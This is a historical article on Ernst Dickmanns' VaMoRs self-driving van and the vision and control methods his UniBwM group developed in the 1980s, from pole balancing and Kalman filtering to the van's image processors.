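# Ernst Dickmanns' VaMoRs and vision-based autonomous driving on European highways in the 1980s

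## Machine vision around 1980 and Dickmanns' plan

VaMoRs was a five-ton Mercedes van that could drive itself using onboard video cameras and microprocessors. A group led by Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer, at the university of the German armed forces (UniBwM) in Neubiberg, near Munich, equipped it in the mid-1980s. In 1987 it drove along a Bavarian autobahn not yet open to traffic at up to 96 km/h, the fastest its engine allowed.

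In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan steered cars automatically by laying cables under the road surface and sending alternating current through them. Two coils on a car's front bumper picked up the magnetic field, and the car used their signals to work out how far it had strayed from the cable. Tsugawa (2015), in *A Technological History of Automated Driving of Automobiles*, reports that a Japanese car reached 100 km/h this way on a test track in 1967. But the cable had to be buried and kept live, and the method hardly spread beyond test tracks and a few bus stops. It still remained an option, and the Eduard Rhein Stiftung's award citation, *For pioneering contributions to autonomic driving*, lists induction loops in the pavement among the ideas of the 1970s. A camera needs no change to the road, since lane markings and guard rails are already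 there, but they are difficult to find in a picture.

### Vehicles with cameras before 1980

Research vehicles had carried television cameras since the 1960s, mostly indoors. *A Mobile Automaton* (Nilsson, 1969) described a wheeled vehicle at the Stanford Research Institute in California that had a camera and was controlled by a separate computer. The project focused mainly on programs that stored information about the surroundings and planned a sequence of movements. Nearby, Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Project put a camera on the Stanford Cart, a platform on four bicycle wheels, and linked it to the laboratory's computer by television and radio. John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford University project, had cars in mind. In his essay *Computer Controlled Cars*, he judged the driving programs to be the most difficult part of the job and the time they would take "very difficult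 to predict".

In the cart's best-known runs, in October 1979, Hans Moravec got it to cross a room full of chairs without help. It stood still, took pictures, computed for ten to fifteen minutes, rolled forward about a metre and stopped again. A 20 m course took about five hours. The cart was slow partly because it had to find its own way around objects whose positions it had not been given. The method was also limited because the cart got no new information about its position while it was rolling.

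A Japanese car came closer to what Dickmanns would attempt. In 1977 the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory in Tsukuba, a government institute, ran a passenger car that followed the guard rails beside a test track. It carried two television cameras, one mounted above the other. An object appears at slightly different heights in the two pictures, and the difference gives its distance by triangulation. Yatabe, Hirose and Tsugawa (1991), in *Autonomous Navigation of the Vehicle with Vision System*, put the range at 5 to 20 m. Hirose (1985), in *A Recognition Method of 2 Dimensional Distribution of Obstacles*, described an earlier version that covered only a strip about 6.4 m wide and 1 m deep, 9 m in front of the car. Fixed circuits processed the pictures, rather than a program. The car could not detect painted lane markings, although popular accounts often describe it as following them.

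Sources disagree about how fast and how far the car went. Tsugawa, who worked on it, gives 30 km/h, and the 1991 paper confirms that as the top speed on the test track, so this figure is fairly safe. Dickmanns, in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, gives about 10 km/h over a short distance. ITS Asia-Pacific's *1970 Intelligent Vehicle (Japan)*, summarizing an older survey by Tsugawa, also gives 10 km/h, for a drive in which the car avoided an obstacle. These accounts probably mix two sets of tests. In the 1980s the laboratory gave the same car a way of tracking its position from the turning of its wheels, and Tsugawa reports that it then drove to a goal 200 to 300 m away at around 10 km/h. Those tests don't fully explain the lower speed, however, because Dickmanns cites a paper from 1979, before they took place. The figure of 50 m for 1977 is not as safe as the 30 km/h, since it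 comes from *Prof. Schmidhuber's highlights of robot car history*, a list by a computer scientist who had no part in the work.

### From a picture to a steering command

A computer stores a black-and-white video image as a table of numbers, one for the brightness of each picture element, or pixel. Even a small image of 240 by 240 pixels holds 57,600 numbers, and European video delivered 25 images a second, so about 1.4 million numbers arrived every second. The cheap 8-bit microprocessors of the late 1970s executed only a few hundred thousand simple instructions per second, so they could not even read the images as fast as they arrived, let alone interpret them.

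A program can cut the numbers down by looking only for edge features, short lines where the brightness changes sharply. Suppose neighbouring pixels in one row have the values 60, 62, 61, 180 and 183. There is an edge between the third and the fourth, and if the rows above and below show a similar jump, the program can replace all these pixels with a position and a direction. The border of a white lane marking makes a good edge, but so does a shadow or a seam in the concrete, and the program can't tell which it is from the edge alone.

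The next difficulty is perspective projection, the way in which a three-dimensional scene falls onto a flat image. Take a camera at height *h* above a flat road, looking horizontally ahead. A point on the road at distance *Z* in front of the camera and *X* to the side appears

- *f h / Z* below the horizon, and
- *f X / Z* to the side of the centre line,

where *f* is the focal length, expressed in pixels. With a camera 2 m up and a focal length of 500 pixels (round numbers, for illustration), a point 10 m away lies 100 rows below the horizon, a point 50 m away lies 20 rows below it, and a point 100 m away lies 10 rows below it. The whole stretch from 50 to 100 m has to fit into ten rows. An error of one row means about 10 cm at a distance of 10 m, but about 2.5 m at a distance of 50 m. And the formula gives a distance at all only because it assumes that the point lies on a flat road. Without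 some such assumption, every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel, and a single image cannot show which of them it was.

Steering depends on the vehicle's state, meaning the quantities that describe its motion at one instant, such as its distance from the lane's edge, the angle between its heading and the road, and its speed. From the state and the position of the steering wheel, one can calculate where the vehicle will be a moment later. Some of these quantities, especially speed, are not visible in a single image.

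A feedback control loop uses the state to keep the vehicle on course. The system measures how far the vehicle is from where it should be, turns the wheel by an amount that depends on the error, and repeats this many times a second. Tsugawa treats any automated vehicle that follows a course as such a system, with lateral guidance (steering) and longitudinal guidance (throttle and brakes) as its two halves. Each round corrects small errors left by the last, but the loop fails if the measurements arrive too late. If a computer needs ten seconds to process an image, a car moving at 108 km/h has travelled 300 m before the steering command is ready.

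### An aerospace engineer among vision researchers

Dickmanns came to machine vision from aerospace engineering. Born in 1936, he studied aeronautics in Aachen and later control engineering at Princeton, and worked at the German aerospace research establishment from 1961. According to Lifehacker Australia, which draws on a 2010 oral history interview, his doctoral thesis was on trajectory optimisation for a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere. Trajectory optimisation means finding the sequence of control inputs that takes a craft to its goal most efficiently or within given limits. He continued this work at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Back in Germany, he helped to position a communications satellite in 1974 and became acting head of the research centre at Oberpfaffenhofen, which had almost 700 people. By his own account, he learned the state of the art in processing aircraft and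 satellite images there. In 1975 he took up a chair at UniBwM.

Most computer vision researchers had a background in computer science or artificial intelligence, and according to Dickmanns they started from the image. They inverted the perspective of one picture to get positions in space, did the same with the next, and subtracted the two results to find how things had moved. The subtraction magnifies every error. With the camera above, an error of one row shifts a point 30 m away by 0.9 m. If the two images are a tenth of a second apart, the estimated speed is then off by 9 m/s, or over 30 km/h. A control engineer would rather start with the moving body and its equations of motion, and use each image only to correct what the equations predict (prediction-error feedback).

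This account comes from a competitor and probably makes the division cleaner than it was. The builders of the Tsukuba car published in the journals of Japan's Society of Instrument and Control Engineers, so Dickmanns was not the only one to approach machine vision from control engineering. Their methods were simpler, though. In one of the two that Yatabe and colleagues describe, the car used data from the vision system to look up the right control command in a stored table.

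### The bet on microprocessors

Dickmanns made machine vision the long-term research goal of his institute in 1977, according to *Time line "Road vehicles with the sense of vision", UniBwM*, a page on his own website, Dyna-Vision. One of his two reasons came from German research policy as he had known it at Oberpfaffenhofen. Industry was to work on things a few years away, applied research institutes on things up to ten years away, and universities on anything beyond that. A problem too hard for any computer on the market was therefore suitable for a new university.

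The other was a forecast. Dickmanns reasoned that microprocessor performance was increasing tenfold every four to five years, the time a German doctoral student needed for a thesis. Each generation of students would therefore start with machines ten times as fast as those of the last. Over two to three decades, or about five generations, he expected performance to increase by a factor of a million, funded by the general market rather than his budget.

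The sum is slightly too high, because five factors of ten make only 100,000. A millionfold gain takes six, or 24 to 30 years, which is the far end of his range. A gain of that size would cut a day-long computation to less than a tenth of a second, so even programs that looked hopeless in 1977 might one day keep up with a moving vehicle. The forecast implies a doubling time of 14 to 18 months. Dickmanns still held to the rule a quarter of a century later, when he predicted in *Vision for ground vehicles* that it would continue to hold in the near future.

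McCarthy had expected the programs to be the slow and unpredictable part, and faster processors would not remove that difficulty. The forecast could also justify spending minutes on each full image while waiting for the hardware to catch up, which is what Dickmanns says almost everyone else did. He instead planned for his group to evaluate about ten images a second from the start and to drop whatever the processors of the day could not handle at that rate. His group would then use the growth in computing power to take on harder tasks, while other groups counted on it for speed.

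Hence a plan that ran from easy movements to difficult ones, with the number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a body can move, as the rough measure. A body in free flight has six: it can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes. Aerospace applications needed all of them, which was too much to begin with. The order was:

1. Balance a rod on an electric cart that can only move back and forth. The cart has one degree of freedom and has to react fast, but the picture is plain and a few edges suffice.
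2. Dock a model satellite that floats on an air cushion over a flat plate. It has three degrees of freedom and moves sluggishly, with thrusters that are either on or off.
3. Drive a road vehicle. On level ground this again means three degrees of freedom, now with continuous control and with edges that vary far more from one scene to the next.
4. Land an aircraft, and then a helicopter, with all six degrees of freedom and controls that affect one another.

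Cars were thus a stage on the way to flight. Dickmanns appears to have been working on road vehicles before Daimler-Benz approached him. The timeline lists a first doctoral thesis on visual road guidance, done in a simulator, in 1982 and the purchase of the van in 1984. Dickmanns and his doctoral student Alfred Zapp gave a conference paper on guiding land vehicles along roadways in 1985, and the joint work with Daimler-Benz began in 1986. His goal of flight may explain why Lifehacker Australia's version of the interview says that road vehicles did not cross his mind until the company approached him.

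It is harder to check how much of the plan existed in advance. Dickmanns wrote down a work programme in 1980, but in an 18-page internal report, and the reasoning about doctoral generations comes from accounts he wrote decades later. He also had a case to make in those accounts. The preface to Dyna-Vision's *Review 2020* (2020) says that he began in 2013 to document his university's pioneering contributions for the general public, and that some books had left out historical facts or made false claims. The main scholarly history of the field, Kröger's *From Automated to Autonomous Driving*, is not fully independent either, because UniBwM funded it. The order in which the work appeared does support the story, with the rod in 1982, the van on the road in 1986 and landing approaches later.

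### Why the autobahn

Earlier experimenters had sent small, slow machines through laboratories or imitations of planetary terrain, which are visually complicated. Dickmanns wanted a setting that was visually simple but still of practical use, and chose the motorway. An autobahn has no crossroads or traffic lights, and the law keeps pedestrians, cyclists and animals off it. Its builders follow fixed rules, joining straights and bends with clothoids, curves whose curvature changes linearly along their length, so the road never bends abruptly and a few numbers describe the next stretch. Writing from a Japanese perspective, Tsugawa (2013) similarly argues in *Survey on Automated Driving Systems* that, apart from dedicated roads, motorways suit automated driving best because they have an orderly layout and no pedestrians or bicycles, whereas city streets require advanced obstacle detection.

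The obvious objection was speed, since a vehicle that needs minutes to move a metre is unsuitable for a motorway. Dickmanns answered by calculating how many times the system could measure each slice of road before the vehicle reached it. At 108 km/h a vehicle covers 30 m in a second, so at ten images a second it moves 3 m between images. If the system measures the road from 5 m to 30 m ahead, each slice stays in this zone for 25 m of travel and is measured about eight times. At 36 km/h the vehicle moves 1 m between images, and the number of measurements rises to 25.

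Very little changes from one image to the next. In a bend with a radius of one kilometre, the direction of the road turns by less than a fifth of a degree over 3 m. A program that has found the lane marking in one image can therefore predict almost exactly where it will be in the next, and search only there. If it mistakes a shadow for the marking once, it has several more chances to detect the error. High speed was therefore not an obstacle in itself, as long as the images came quickly enough.

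Dickmanns' plan left out stopping for obstacles on the road. The look-ahead distance he assumed, 30 m, was enough for following the road, but a car braking hard from 108 km/h, losing 8 m/s every second, needs about 56 m to stop.

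## Laboratory trials before the van

Dickmanns' group developed prediction-error feedback in the laboratory, first by balancing a pole on a small cart, then with a floating platform and a driving simulator. The pole experiment is the clearest example of how the method works.

### A pole on an electric cart

The cart, about 43 cm long, was a commercial product for teaching control engineering. A hinge held the foot of a thin pole and let it tip only forwards or backwards. To keep the pole upright, the cart had to drive under it whenever it leaned, much as a person balances a broomstick on one hand. The group chose this task in 1978. One doctoral student, G. Haas, took on finding the pole in the image, and another, H.-G. Meissner, took on estimating its motion and controlling the cart.

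For a uniform pole of length *L* that leans by a small angle *θ* (in radians), the equation of motion is

*θ″ = (3 / 2L) · (g θ − a)*

where *θ″* is the angular acceleration, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *a* is the acceleration of the cart. Gravity pulls the leaning pole further over, and the cart counters by accelerating towards the side on which the pole leans. The heaviest pole weighed 180 g and the cart 8.1 kg, so the pole hardly pushed the cart about and one can treat *a* as a free choice.

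If the cart does nothing, the lean soon grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of √(2*L*/3*g*), the time constant. This is 0.26 s for a 1 m pole and 0.18 s for a 0.5 m pole, so shorter poles fall faster. *Electro cart balancing a rod*, a page on Dickmanns' website, gives the reciprocal of the 1 m figure, 3.8 radians per second. A 1 m pole that starts at rest with a lean of 1° reaches about 23° after one second, when even the cart's full acceleration of 8 m/s² could hardly save it. Even two seconds per image would have been too slow for this task, and a quarter of an hour was typical in the late 1970s, according to Dickmanns and Wuensche (1999), in *Dynamic Vision for Perception and Control of Motion*.

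### One cycle of prediction and correction

The state of the system consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Position must be included because the pole can stay balanced while the cart rolls away at constant speed. An image shows the position and angle directly, but neither of the speeds.

Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, gave the method in general form. (Volker Graefe was the colleague whose institute built the image processors.) The computer repeats four steps:

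1. Predict the state at the time of the next image from the last estimate, the equation of motion and the command to the cart.
2. Calculate from the predicted state where an edge of the pole should appear in the image.
3. Look near that place and measure where the edge really is.
4. Correct the predicted state by a gain times the difference between the measured and the predicted edge position.

The cycle computes *x\* = A x + B u*, then *y\* = f(x\*)*, then *x = x\* + K (y − y\*)*. Here *x* is the state, *u* is the command, *y* is the edge position, and an asterisk marks a predicted value. *A* and *B* come from the equation of motion, *f* is the perspective projection, and *K* is the gain.

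The following numbers are an illustration, not data from the experiment, and they leave out the cart's own position and speed. For a pole of 1 m and a cycle of 0.1 s, the equation of motion leads to

- *θ\* = 1.075 θ + 0.102 ω − 0.435 a*
- *ω\* = 1.51 θ + 1.075 ω − 8.81 a*

with the angle *θ* in degrees, the angular speed *ω* in degrees per second and *a* in m/s². Suppose the last estimate was a lean of 2.0° and a speed of 5.0°/s, and the cart is accelerating at 0.5 m/s². The prediction is then 2.44° and 4.0°/s: the pole will lean further, but the cart has begun to slow its fall.

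If the camera views the pole from the side at 200 pixels per metre, a point on the pole's edge 0.8 m above the hinge should appear 6.8 pixels to the side of the hinge. If the computer finds it at 7.8 pixels instead, the error is one pixel, or 0.36°. With gains of 0.2° and 1.0°/s per pixel, the corrected state is 2.64° and 5.0°/s. The computer uses this state to calculate the next command to the cart, and the cycle repeats.

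The estimate of the angular speed improved even though nothing measured it, because the equation of motion links speed to angle. A pole that has tipped further than expected has probably been falling faster than expected. With these gains, an error in the starting guess shrinks by roughly a third per cycle, so less than 2% of it remains after ten cycles, or one second.

### What the pole cart achieved

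*Pole balancing*, another page on the website, dates the first success to 1981, but the printed record confirms it only by 1982. In his doctoral thesis, *Steuerung dynamischer Systeme aufgrund bildhafter Informationen*, Meissner (1982) reported controlling a real system in real time from visual information alone. He received his doctorate on 20 July 1982. He also called the dynamic model decisive because it allowed control with little image data. This shows that the model was part of the method from the beginning and that Dickmanns did not read it back into the work later. The group presented the cart at two conferences in 1982, in Karlsruhe and Braunlage.

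The prediction also saved computing time, because the computer had to search only a small part of each image. Dickmanns and Graefe put that part at less than 1% and wrote that two 8-bit microprocessors were then enough, while *Pole balancing* reports five in the whole image-processing system. Dickmanns and Graefe also described a simpler second step than the one above, in which the system searched where the pole had last been or, when the pole was moving fast, adjusted that position using its estimated velocity. The full equation of motion was therefore more important for estimating the state than for choosing where to search. At the start, when there was nothing to predict from, searching along one horizontal line through the middle of the image was enough to find the pole.

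The group balanced poles of 0.5, 1 and 2 m, though Dickmanns and Graefe give the shortest as 0.4 m. The 2 m pole bent and vibrated, which the equation for a rigid pole does not cover, so the group measured its position near the points that stay still during the vibration. The cart also kept the pole balanced on an uneven surface and with the camera tilted sideways by up to 15°. Fast movement blurred the pole in the image, so Haas and Graefe designed a filter to find it despite the blur.

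Dickmanns believes this was probably the first time anyone had controlled a really dynamic scene by real-time computer vision. The Tsukuba car had followed guard rails by camera at 30 km/h in 1977, so the claim depends on what counts as dynamic, or as a computer. The claim in *Pole balancing* is narrower and easier to defend because it is limited to general-purpose microprocessors, and the Japanese car used fixed circuits.

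Apart from its speed, the task was an easy test of vision. The system was given the pole's shape and could ignore the background. The pole moved in a single plane, so the computer did not have to calculate its distance. The camera cannot have been mounted on the cart, because the system also read the cart's position from the image. On a road vehicle the camera moves too, so everything in the picture moves.

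### Choosing the gain

Meissner used a Luenberger observer, which the American engineer David Luenberger had published in 1964. The designer chooses the gains before the experiment, and they stay fixed. High gains remove errors quickly but let more measurement noise into the estimate, while low gains give a smooth estimate that lags when somebody nudges the pole. *Methods developed and proven*, again from the website, explains that Meissner chose the observer because it was simple and good enough for a well-behaved process.

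A Kalman filter, named after Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960, uses the same correction but computes the gain afresh in every cycle. For a single quantity that one can measure directly, the rule is

*K = P / (P + R)*

where *P* is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.3° and the measurement by 0.4°, the gain is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, and the filter moves its estimate about a third of the way towards the measurement. If the next image is blurred and the typical measurement error rises to 1.2°, the gain falls to 0.06 and the filter almost ignores the image.

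The filter also updates the variance of its estimate. Each correction lowers the variance from *P* to (1 − *K*) *P*. The next prediction raises it again, multiplying it by *A*² and adding *Q*, an allowance for whatever the model leaves out, such as friction or a push. With several quantities, matrices replace the single numbers, but the logic is the same. The engineer still has to estimate *Q* and *R*, and if those values are bad, the filter will give too much weight to either the prediction or the measurement.

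When the noise stays the same from image to image, the Kalman gain settles at a constant value, and the filter becomes a Luenberger observer with well-chosen gains. The extra computation is useful when measurement quality changes, for instance when something hides part of the object. Hans-Joachim Wünsche, the next doctoral student on the project, compared the two methods on the pole cart in 1983 and 1984. The group then switched to recursive estimation with explicit uncertainties for all its vision work. The improved system kept the pole upright even while someone moved a similar rod by hand through the camera's view. Knowing a prediction's uncertainty helps here, because the program can discard an edge that lies implausibly far from the expected place.

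### The alternative of subtracting images

The approach that Dickmanns and Graefe called conventional got velocity by subtracting successive images, which magnifies every error.

If each angle reading of the pole in the example has a random error of one pixel, or 0.36°, the difference between two readings has a typical error √2 times as large. Dividing by the 0.1 s between readings gives a speed error of 5.1°/s, about as large as the pole's actual speed of about 5°/s. More frequent images increase the error, because the same error in the difference is divided by a shorter time. At 25 images a second, it grows to about 13°/s. The observer with the gains above, given the same noisy readings ten times a second, has a typical speed error of only about 1.1°/s.

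That comparison favours the observer because it assumes that the equation of motion is exact. Averaging many differences would also reduce the noise, but a falling pole leaves little time for it. The observer can smooth without the same delay because the equation already accounts for the expected change from one image to the next. The observer has no such advantage when nobody can describe an object's motion beforehand.

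Subtraction also requires the computer to keep at least one old image, or the features extracted from it, and to match points in the old image to points in the new one. With prediction-error feedback, the estimated state already contains everything the earlier images contributed. For the pole cart, that means storing four numbers, plus their uncertainties with a Kalman filter, instead of the 57,600 pixels of even a small image. The computer compares the new image with the predicted state, as Dickmanns (1992) later explained in *A General Dynamic Vision Architecture for UGV and UAV*, so it can discard the old image. This was a large practical gain on the processors of the early 1980s.

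The contrast with the rest of the field was less sharp than Dickmanns' later accounts suggest. In 1988 he and Graefe wrote that the American researcher Donald Gennery had taken a similar approach in 1981 and 1982, and that two other groups seemed to be heading the same way. The survey of the state of the art in Wünsche's *Bewegungssteuerung durch Rechnersehen* (1988), the book version of his thesis, has sections on both "differencing" and "integrating" methods. *Methods developed and proven* describes Kalman filtering as common in the vision community, though only for smoothing positions within the image. The group can more safely claim as its own the use of a physical model of the moving body in a loop fast enough to control it.

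### Docking on an air cushion

The second machine, the model satellite, was a platform of about 7 kg that floated over a rigid table of roughly 2 by 2 m. Jets of compressed air pushed it along or turned it. With almost no friction, the platform kept drifting until an opposite jet stopped it, so the controller needed its speed to make it arrive gently. The jets also turned with the platform, so the direction of every push depended on its heading.

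This time the camera moved with the vehicle. From its images, the computer had to estimate two position coordinates, the heading, and the rate at which each of the three was changing. The group approached the task in stages. *Satellite model plant* lists a 1985 paper on controlling the rotation alone and 1986 papers on the complete rendezvous. Wünsche (1987), in *Erfassung und Steuerung von Bewegungen durch Rechnersehen*, presented the result as a general method for seeing in three dimensions with one camera, provided that the surrounding objects are known.

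That condition makes a single camera sufficient. An image alone does not show how far away a point lies along its line of sight. But given the shape of the docking partner and an assumed position, the computer can calculate exactly where each corner should appear in the image. If the corners appear elsewhere, it adjusts the assumed position. It recovers depth over several cycles because only one motion fits both the images and the equations.

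To make the adjustment, the computer works out how far each corner would shift in the image if one of the state quantities changed slightly. These sensitivities also show which corners are worth measuring. If a box that the camera sees exactly face on turns by 5°, its front face looks only 0.4% narrower. That is less than half a pixel on a face 100 pixels wide, so the width gives almost no information about the angle. About eight corners of the docking partner were usually visible, but the hardware could follow only four. According to Dickmanns (1993), in *The 4-D Approach to Visual Control of Autonomous Systems*, the system chose the four itself and changed them as the view changed. He thought other researchers had widely adopted the Kalman filter but had not appreciated this use of the sensitivities.

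Wünsche also had the filter process the measurements one at a time, so it could still work when a corner was hidden. Even one measured coordinate could correct all six quantities a little. With no measurements, the computer used the prediction alone. This works for short gaps, but over longer ones the estimate drifts because small errors in the model and the state add up without correction.

In the full trial, the table held several objects, and the computer had data on their shapes but not their positions. The platform had to recognise the situation, pick out a particular object and dock with it. In *Object Recognition and Real-Time Relative State Estimation Under Egomotion*, Dickmanns (1987) used the task to show that the model and only the latest image were enough for a complete estimate, including the velocities. *An Integrated Approach to Feature Based Dynamic Vision* (Dickmanns, 1988)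 gives cycle times of around 0.1 s.

The platform showed that the method could recover distance and cope with a moving camera, neither of which the pole experiment had required. But the movements were slow, the docking partner stood still, and every object had flat faces and a shape stored in advance. In traffic, both camera and object normally move, a case that Dickmanns and Graefe described in 1988 as much more difficult and still under investigation. They also conceded that the program for finding corners, written for the group's older image processor, was hard to generalise.

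Dickmanns' plan put docking before driving, but the two projects overlapped. The platform work ran until 1987, and by then the van was already on the road, so the van did not have to wait for a successful docking. The projects could still share methods, and Wünsche finished his comparison of the filters in time for both.

### A computed car and a projected road

The simulator led directly to the van. The group set it up from 1979, modeling it on pilot-training simulators but putting a camera in the pilot's place. A computer calculated the motion of a car, and a graphics system drew the road as the driver would see it and projected it onto a curved screen. A television camera filmed the screen, processors searched the picture for the edges of the road, and their steering command went back to the simulated car. Engineers call this a hardware-in-the-loop simulation because real equipment, here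 the camera and processors, takes part in a loop that is otherwise calculated.

The camera could also sit on a three-axis rotating platform that reproduced a vehicle's pitching and rolling. Its hydraulic drives could follow vibrations up to about 10 Hz in pitch and yaw. *Hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) simulation* gives repeatability as the main reason for this expense. On a real road, the light and the vehicle's path vary between runs, so it is hard to tell whether a better result came from a changed program or a changed scene. In the simulator, the group could repeat the same bend or switch to another type of road within moments.

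The graphics system could draw only lines. Such plain scenes left the processors less to do, which suited the group's rule of about ten images a second. The system took every second half-frame of the video signal (either the odd or the even lines of a picture), which gave it 80 ms for each one, or 12.5 a second.

It is unclear when a computer first steered the simulated car from camera images of the screen. Dickmanns credits Meissner with closing the loop in his 1982 thesis. Meissner's summary mentions the guidance of a simulated vehicle, but it reports control by camera only for "a real system", which must be the pole. *Table of „Firsts“ in ‚Dynamic machine vision / Visual guidance of autonomous vehicles‘*, on Dickmanns' website, gives 1984 for the first simulated road guidance in real time with the group's image processor, at 10 Hz. Alfred Zapp's 1985 internal report on first driving tests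 with a television camera as a real component of the simulator also supports the later date. Meissner probably showed that the scheme worked in principle, and the full loop ran at a useful speed about two years later.

The simulated road was made of clean lines, without the shadows, dirt and worn paint that were most likely to mislead a program that looks for edges. The simulated car followed its equations exactly, so a program that predicted its motion with the same equations had a perfect model, which would not be possible with a real van. Success in the simulator showed that the loop was fast and stable enough to steer a car, but gave little evidence that the program would find the road in a natural scene.

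The group reduced that gap by showing the camera videotapes and 8 mm films, shot from cars on motorways and in cities and from a landing aircraft, while the processors followed edges in the pictures in real time. The film projector was not synchronised with the television camera, so the picture's brightness fluctuated badly, but Dickmanns and Graefe report that the programs still tracked the edges reliably. These tests could show that the system detected the road, but not that it could keep a vehicle on it, because the recorded view did not change with steering.

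By 1987 G. Eberl had used the same simulator for the plan's final goal, complete aircraft landings, from a distance of 2 km. The system took all twelve state variables except airspeed from the camera. For road vehicles, the results were good enough by 1984 for Dickmanns to buy the van with part of his institute's initial funding.

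## The VaMoRs van and its computers

In 1984 Dickmanns bought a Daimler-Benz L 508 D, a standard panel van, and a small company near the university converted it. VaMoRs stands for *Versuchsfahrzeug für autonome Mobilität und Rechnersehen*, "experimental vehicle for autonomous mobility and computer vision". The van was ready for its first tests in 1985. The group needed equations for how it responded to its controls so that they could predict its motion as they had predicted the pole's. Students worked these equations out in their theses until mid-1986.

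According to Dickmanns, his institute's initial funding paid for both the van and its conversion, and Daimler-Benz had no part in either. *Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986*, a page on his website, also describes six years of work on road vehicles without an outside partner. In 1988 Dickmanns and Graefe thanked Daimler-Benz for support, along with the federal research ministry, the German Research Foundation and the aerospace company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm. This does not contradict his account, because the joint project with the carmaker had been running for two years by then. The group did have outside money before that project, since the ministry funded its research on interpreting moving scenes from 1982 to 1984.

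### Fitting out the van

The van had room for a standard 19-inch industrial rack for laboratory electronics, and for people to work beside it. A generator supplied 220 volts, the German mains voltage, so the group could run ordinary equipment on the road. In *Intelligent Navigation for Autonomous Robots Using Dynamic Vision*, Hock and Dickmanns (1992) called the van a "rolling fieldlab" with operators and supervisors on board.

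*Van VaMoRs (1985–2004)*, the website's data sheet, gives the generator's output as 6 kVA and the van's mass as 4,000 kg, so "five-ton" probably refers to the permitted weight. An electric motor in the left front wheel bay turned the steering, and hydraulic pressure of 90 bar worked the brakes. The computer also controlled the throttle. The brakes could slow the van at up to 5.5 m/s², so it needed about 65 m to stop from its top speed of 96 km/h.

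In 1991, the group moved to a new type of processor, the transputer, and installed a 10 kVA generator with external cooling to supply the extra electricity its computers needed. The cooling reduced the van's top speed to about 80 km/h.

### Two cameras on a movable platform

A wide-angle lens shows both edges of the road close to the van, as steering requires, but it makes distant objects very small. A lens with a longer focal length enlarges them but narrows the view. With the focal length of 500 pixels from the earlier example, a car 1.7 m wide and 100 m away is 8.5 pixels wide in the picture, and a picture 320 pixels wide covers about 35°. Tripling the focal length makes the car about 25 pixels wide but cuts the view to 12°. The group therefore mounted two cameras side by side, a wide-angle camera for the road's edges and a long-focus camera for obstacles and other details further away.

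Two cameras could instead have measured distance by triangulation, as on the Tsukuba car. Dickmanns and Graefe did not think it was settled how many cameras were best for seeing depth. They already got depth from the van's motion over several images, so they thought a second camera would be more useful for seeing further.

The cameras sat on a platform that could pan and tilt, at first on the dashboard and from 1991 hanging from the roof. The long lens made panning necessary. In a bend with a 200 m radius, the road 50 m ahead lies about 7° to the side of the van's heading. The lens in the example reaches only 6° to each side, so a fixed camera would lose the road. In an autobahn bend with a 1 km radius, the angle is only 1.4°, and panning matters much less. Hock and Dickmanns also wanted the platform for finding the road at the start, keeping a possible obstacle centred in the picture and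 reducing blur.

Turning a camera quickly also blurs the image. Dickmanns and Graefe proposed ignoring the images during such movements and briefly letting the van drive on the prediction alone. They also planned to steady the camera platform with inertial sensors, which measure rotation directly. In 1988 they were still tuning this in the simulator, and the van did not have stabilised gaze until 1993.

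The van probably followed the road with the wide-angle camera alone in its early drives, although Dickmanns lists two cameras in its original equipment of 1986. The summary of Mysliwetz's 1990 doctoral thesis on interpreting the road images, *Parallelrechnerbasierte Bildfolgen-Interpretation zur autonomen Fahrzeugführung*, describes image sequences from a single camera. Dickmanns and Graefe discussed the second camera's long lens mainly under future development.

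### From the video signal to the steering

Graefe (1984), in *Two Multi-Processor Systems for Low-Level Real-Time Vision*, called the group's two image processors "pre-processors", which would reduce the images to a few measurements for another computer to interpret. BVV 1, with 8-bit Intel 8085 processors, had served the pole cart and the docking platform. It could read up to six windows from each image and, according to *Some remarks to the historical background for digital real-time vision*, ran at about 5 MHz. BVV 2, in the van, had about a dozen 16-bit processors, mostly the Intel 8086. These were standard industrial parts, and the group's own contribution was the way it connected them.

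One cycle ran as follows:

1. The camera sends 50 half-images, or fields, a second. As in the simulator, the system uses one every 80 ms, here as a grid of 320 by 120 pixels.
2. The pixels travel along a shared connection, the video bus, to all the image processors. Each processor copies the pixels inside its own windows as they go past. Nothing stores the whole picture.
3. The processors search their windows for edge features, all at the same time, and pass on the position and direction of each edge they find.
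4. A PC compares these edges with the ones its road model predicted, and a filter like the one Wünsche had tested on the pole cart corrects the estimated state of the van and the shape of the road.
5. From the new estimate, the PC calculates the commands for steering and speed, which small microprocessors near the actuators carry out. The estimate also determines where the windows go in the next field.

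*Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986* describes the first step as using every second field. That would give 25 fields a second, not 12.5, so the description presumably refers to every second field of one kind (odd lines or even lines). Skipping the rest gave the processors more time.

Sources also differ about which computer held the road model. Hock and Dickmanns report that in 1987 the 8086 boards and a single Intel 80286 PC, which handled the higher levels of processing, were enough to drive the van at 96 km/h. According to *Custom-designed microprocessor systems BVVx*, two general-purpose processors inside BVV 2 did the estimation, while the PC handled control commands and interaction with the human operator. This paper probably describes a slightly later arrangement, because the group began adding faster 80386 boards at this middle level in 1987.

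### The data budget

One field has 320 × 120 = 38,400 pixels. A 32 × 32 window has 1,024 pixels, or about 2.7% of the field. At 12.5 fields a second, a processor with one window receives 12,800 pixels a second, compared with 480,000 for the whole field. If an 8086 executes roughly half a million instructions a second, it has about 40 instructions for each pixel in the window. If it had to process the whole field, it would have only about one instruction per pixel, barely enough to read each one.

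The van's computers were far too slow to analyze images in full while driving. Dickmanns and Graefe cite a 1978 estimate by the computer scientist Raj Reddy that dividing an image into meaningful regions takes about 1,000 operations per pixel. At that rate, one field would require 38 million operations, which would take a single 8086 more than a minute. At 96 km/h, the van would travel 1.6 km in a minute, compared with 2.1 m in each 80 ms cycle.

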